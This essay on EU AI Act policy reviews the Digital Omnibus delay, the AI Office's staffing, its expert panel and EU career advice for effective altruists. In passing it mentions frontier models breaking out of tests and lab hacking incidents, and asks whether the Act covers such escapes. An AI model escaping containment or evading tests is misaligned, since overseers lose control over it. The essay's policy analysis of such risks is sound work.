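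The Commission had wanted the countdown to the rules taking effect to begin only once it had confirmed that the standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations, reports that Parliament and the Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan, but the rules will apply on those dates even if the standards aren't ready.

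The sixteen-month delay also has a lasting effect because it lets more systems qualify for an exemption for older systems. If a company starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027, it can generally keep selling that tool after the deadline without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect. After a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, Parliament and the Council added a ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems built for this purpose and general tools that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A provider could comply by filtering what European users see. It could also clean the training data or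 train the model to refuse, which would probably change the product for users everywhere.

Several right-wing groups in Parliament and the liberal Renew group thought the Omnibus simplified too little, while the Greens and the Left accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail", Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the high-risk rules excessive, called the changes more cosmetic than real and complained that Brussels had only gained time.

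Raposo's complaint suggests that MathiasKB was partly right. The high-risk areas and most of the requirements are still there, and the duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. But the delay matters to someone whom a hiring tool rejects in early 2027, because the Act's high-risk rules won't yet apply to the tool. MathiasKB predicted few major changes, so the 16-month postponement of the law's largest part counts as a miss.

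MathiasKB had allowed for an exception, doubting that the Commission would be "shy to suggest large updates" if AI rapidly and visibly transformed society. The new ban fits this exception fairly well, although it came from Parliament and the Council rather than the Commission. The delay fits badly because it resulted from late preparations and worries about competitiveness. A closer match may follow, since the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called in September 2026 for pacing the development of frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

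### "Now or never"

The post's appeal to engage "now or never" relied on the Act being hard to change later. Taken literally, "now or never" was wrong, because the Omnibus added a ban on sexual deepfakes to the Act. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025 but was law by July 2026, so a group that had ignored the Act until January 2026 could still have helped to write it.

A better argument for early engagement is that keeping a rule is easier than adding one. Either removing the chapter on general-purpose models or adding such a chapter today would require the support of the Commission, Parliament and the Council. Supporters trying to add it now would also face an opposed American government and European leaders worried about competitiveness. The people who pushed for the chapter before December 2023 probably achieved more for their effort than they would now.

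"Never" was the harmful half of the slogan, because an organisation that believed it would have stopped working on the Act once it passed and left the standards, the Code of Practice and the Omnibus to companies with permanent staff in Brussels. Civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement in November 2026, as Uuk reported. They may soon have to defend the new dates too. If most of the standards are still missing in 2027, companies will be able to make the same argument for a delay that succeeded in 2026.

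## The new institutions as a training ground and a career

A law can be useful practice even if no other country copies it. MathiasKB called the Act a "smoke-test" for AI governance, a trial run to show whether the basics worked. Monitoring AI takes trial and error, so starting early would give Europe institutions "with plenty of practice" by the time they mattered most.

The career advice fits this argument. If an institution's habits form in its first years, its first employees have unusual influence over them. MathiasKB thought jobs at the AI Board and the national authorities might matter most early on, while "culture and practices are particularly malleable".

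### Where the practice has happened

The Board and the national authorities have had less practice than MathiasKB expected. The Board consists of representatives of the member states, so the usual way onto it is to work for a national government. Uuk reports that it held only its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026, where governments exchanged information on market surveillance, regulatory sandboxes and banned practices. Ireland chaired the meeting because it held the Council presidency, but from March 2027 the Board will have an elected chair who serves for two years.

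The national authorities have more power but have not been able to use most of it. PwC's *Transcript* explains that every member state had to name a market surveillance authority and give it powers to investigate and enforce. Many governments missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. Lawmakers later gave slow national preparations as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027. Someone who joined one of these authorities in 2024 could therefore work there for three years without enforcing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems such as hiring tools.

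The AI Office, which was not in the 2021 draft, has gained most of the practice relevant to transformative AI. Its staff worked with companies on the Code of Practice for a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, which gave them some practice, but not plenty. In a January 2022 comment thread, one forum author hoped for a regulator with more than 20 years' experience of auditing AI code before take-off. The AI Office has had its full powers for four months, and models have already broken out of tests.

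What the staff can learn also depends on what companies show them. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the Office has little control over the definitions it relies on for enforcement. Companies still partly decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to choose. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. Until it does, the staff will get more practice reading safety documents than testing models.

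### Whether the institutions have hardened

The reader who objected to the practice argument in 2021 worried about lock-in and rigidity. So far, the design has not locked in. Lawmakers added the AI Office and the chapter on general-purpose models before the Act passed, and amended the Act within two years of its entry into force. Governments are still suggesting new arrangements. According to Martino Lena, for example, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories.

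One important early choice has lasted, though. Most of the Act's duties still depend on a company placing something on the market, which makes it unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from tests, a doubt that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. That looks like the lock-in the reader feared. But MathiasKB had pointed out the gap in 2021 and lawmakers still chose to exempt research, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the choice well, and waiting a few more years might not have changed their minds.

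More evidence supports the worry about rigidity. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, describes fixed pay scales, hiring that takes months and pressure to balance staff nationalities. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited. After the summer's hacking incidents, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast changes (reported by Uuk, October 2026).

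But the AI Office inherited this rigidity from the Commission, which is more than sixty years old, and not from being founded too early. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, avoided much of the problem because its founders deliberately kept it outside the ordinary civil service system. It can hire most nationalities for many technical jobs and pay more than the usual civil service rates, although, unlike the Office, it has no law to enforce.

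MathiasKB's claim about malleable culture therefore needs a qualification. The first staff of a new unit in Brussels can probably shape how it examines a model, but they can't do much about whom it may hire, what it pays or how long a decision takes.

### The debate over EU careers

People in EA were arguing about European careers before MathiasKB's post. *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU'* (MichaelA, 2022) lists two forum posts from 2019 and one from 2020 on Europe's role in AI governance or careers there. One of the 2019 posts said that the general arguments for Europe were fairly weak and that the best case was personal fit. The American government reserves many jobs for its own citizens, and AI companies had few policy jobs to offer, so a European might do more good at home.

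*Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* appeared in January 2022 and is the longest treatment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The post gives six main arguments on each side and deliberately does not weigh them, although its author thought on balance that the EU was relevant.

Several of the arguments in favour are about timing. Lawmakers were then deciding what terms such as "accuracy" and "robustness" would mean in law, and these definitions could shape industry practice for 15 to 30 years. Officials also need years to build trust and contacts, so if people worried about AGI skipped the smaller decisions, others would hold the influential positions when the big ones came. The post also questioned whether EA could steer AI companies from inside, pointing out that DeepMind had failed to win more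 independence from Google. Only about five EAs were doing this work full-time.

The arguments against start with Europe's weakness in AI. Only 10 of 74 known AGI projects were in the EU, which also had almost no say over military research. European rules might slow American companies more than Chinese ones, because American companies earn more in Europe. Explaining AGI to politicians could set off a race to build it. Nobody could show that EA's recommendations would improve on what the EU would do anyway. And if AGI was less than about five years away, the law would arrive too late to change how companies worked.

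A commenter added that governing AGI would require quick and decisive action, which was easier to imagine from the American government than from the EU. The author replied that this depended on the speed of take-off. American presidents can act within three to six months by executive order, but over longer periods Congress had been deadlocked while the EU kept passing technology laws. For an emergency, the author was relying on the experienced regulator mentioned above already being in place.

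The people who joined the new institutions early did get to work on rules that now bind frontier developers. But the Commission could not enforce those rules until four and a half years after the post, so anyone who expected AGI by 2027 had good reason to work on something else. Michael Aird, who compiled the list of posts, was also unconvinced that more people should join. In *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* (2022), he thought people in AI governance were probably already paying the EU enough attention.

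Once negotiators had agreed on the Act, the debate became more practical. In February 2024 a guide on the forum described the AI Office as the largest opportunity overall and urged readers to apply as soon as it opened. The author, who had worked in EU AI policy for some time, wrote anonymously because openly discussing ways to influence policy could hurt their reputation.

According to the guide, the Office would hire 100 people, about 80 of them from outside the Commission department that would house it. Euronews (2024) reported almost the same plan, citing the minutes of a meeting with diplomats. Applicants would need EU citizenship, a master's degree, good English and a second EU language. Pay would be around $3,000 a month after tax, well below what technology companies offer. The guide recommended taking the EU's standard test for contract staff immediately, since the process took about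 two months. When it was written, some people were already writing to heads of unit.

It also recommended the national authorities, as MathiasKB had, but ranked the AI Office first. This was better advice, though its author, unlike MathiasKB, knew what was in the final deal.

By February 2026, a few current and former Commission officials were recruiting on the forum. They wrote in *More EAs should consider working for the EU* that even fairly junior officials can have wide discretion over technical questions, such as which evaluations frontier developers must run. They think most Commission jobs have little impact and that being in the right unit matters much more than seniority. This broadly supports MathiasKB's advice but makes it harder to follow, because outsiders often cannot tell which units matter.

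The odds of getting in are also poor. The main entry-level exam for permanent officials, the first for generalists since 2019, offered 1,490 places on a reserve list. The officials guessed that about 5% of candidates would get a place and a third of those would get a job, so roughly one candidate in 60 would be hired. A permanent post starts at around €6,000 a month after tax. Most young staff begin with a five-month traineeship instead, and perhaps 10–20% stay on afterwards. The AI Office also advertises contract jobs directly, which is probably a better route for someone with technical skills.

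### Who works at the AI Office

The AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. Eunews reported a target of 140 staff in May 2024. Early in 2025 the Office had around 85, only about 30 of them working on the Act, according to a European Business Review article that called it "massively understaffed". By autumn it had more than 125, according to Transformer. It passed 140 in 2026, two years after it opened.

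Fewer than a third of them work in the AI safety unit, which deals with the most capable models. Its first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, an American research institute. Others came from Google and from Britain's AI Security Institute. The unit still had no head in autumn 2025, more than a year after the Office opened. MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* later reported that the post had been filled.

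Published counts of the safety unit's staff differ a little. Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the figure at 36. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described 38 additional people. Those 38 were probably most of the unit rather than an addition to it, since adding them to a team of 36 would have made more than 70, and the *New York Times* counted only about 40 in late September, according to Uuk.

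A team of around 40 is small for supervising every frontier developer that sells in Europe. Voss had wanted at least 200 people for safety and compliance together. In September 2026 eight think tanks asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. Britain's institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. A small team makes each job more valuable to someone who wants influence, but it limits how much practice the EU can get.

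The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two years (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Panel warns the Office about systemic risks and advises on how to classify and evaluate models, but does not make enforcement decisions. Unlike the Office's staff, Panel members do not have to be EU citizens. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work on policy at OpenAI.

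Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chairs the Panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. MichaelA's list names the author of the January 2022 post only as "Nicolas", which is not enough to identify the author as Moës.

Organisations that work on catastrophic risk have gained access through the Panel. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) welcomed the appointment of its researcher Mantas Mazeika and described the Panel's mandate as squarely within its mission. Five of the 60 members work or used to work at Ó hÉigeartaigh's research centre, according to the University of Cambridge.

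### The dispute over EA links

In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the safety unit have links to EA and that the movement's focus on catastrophe has growing influence. Bertuzzi describes how EA and an AI ethics tradition centred on human rights are competing over which risks regulators should put first. By September, *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, was calling the debate over AI risks divisive.

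"Many" is plausible. The officials' February 2026 post estimates that roughly two dozen people in all the EU institutions belong to EA or are close to it, and that most of the fields it discusses, which include animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, have only one or two each. Well over a dozen could therefore work on AI, which would be a large share of a unit of 40. But the estimate is a guess, and a "link" to EA may be much looser than membership.

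Human rights critics worry that a small team preparing for rogue models will have little time to work on discrimination or surveillance. They can point out that the Code's four compulsory risks do not include discrimination, and that the European Commission lists the Panel's expertise mainly as evaluation, misuse, cybersecurity and systemic risk. Lawmakers also postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which do the most to protect fundamental rights.

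The case for hiring these people is that the law requires someone to assess the risks of losing control of AI and of AI helping people make biological weapons, and few Europeans have the skills to do it. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that many of the best leave for higher pay in the United States. EA has also encouraged people to apply. *European Union, AI Office*, a page on the job board of the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the Office among places that could be especially promising for "helping AGI go well". A high share of EA-linked staff could simply reflect who had studied these risks and was willing to accept the salary.

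The evidence that work on catastrophic risk is crowding out other concerns is weak so far. Late standards and worries about competitiveness explain the delay to the high-risk rules better than a few dozen officials' work on catastrophic risk does. Many of the Commission's first information requests were about copyright. A separate unit handles regulation and compliance, and the AI Office is also preparing a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027.

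Still, the critics have a point about who makes the less visible choices. Deciding what counts as an adequate safety test involves judgements about which harms matter, and a team whose members have similar backgrounds may not notice it is making them. The February 2026 piece argued for more EAs in the Commission precisely because officials have this discretion.

Staff lists show that people worried about catastrophic risk can get jobs and seats on advisory bodies, but not whether these people have changed any of the Commission's decisions. Von der Leyen and her commissioners choose how hard to press American companies, and by late September they had not decided whether to step up regulation, according to the *New York Times* report.

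It is even harder to credit MathiasKB, since no official or Panel member is known to have chosen the job because of the 2021 post. The 2024 guide is more likely to have prompted someone to apply, because it named an office and listed the entry requirements.
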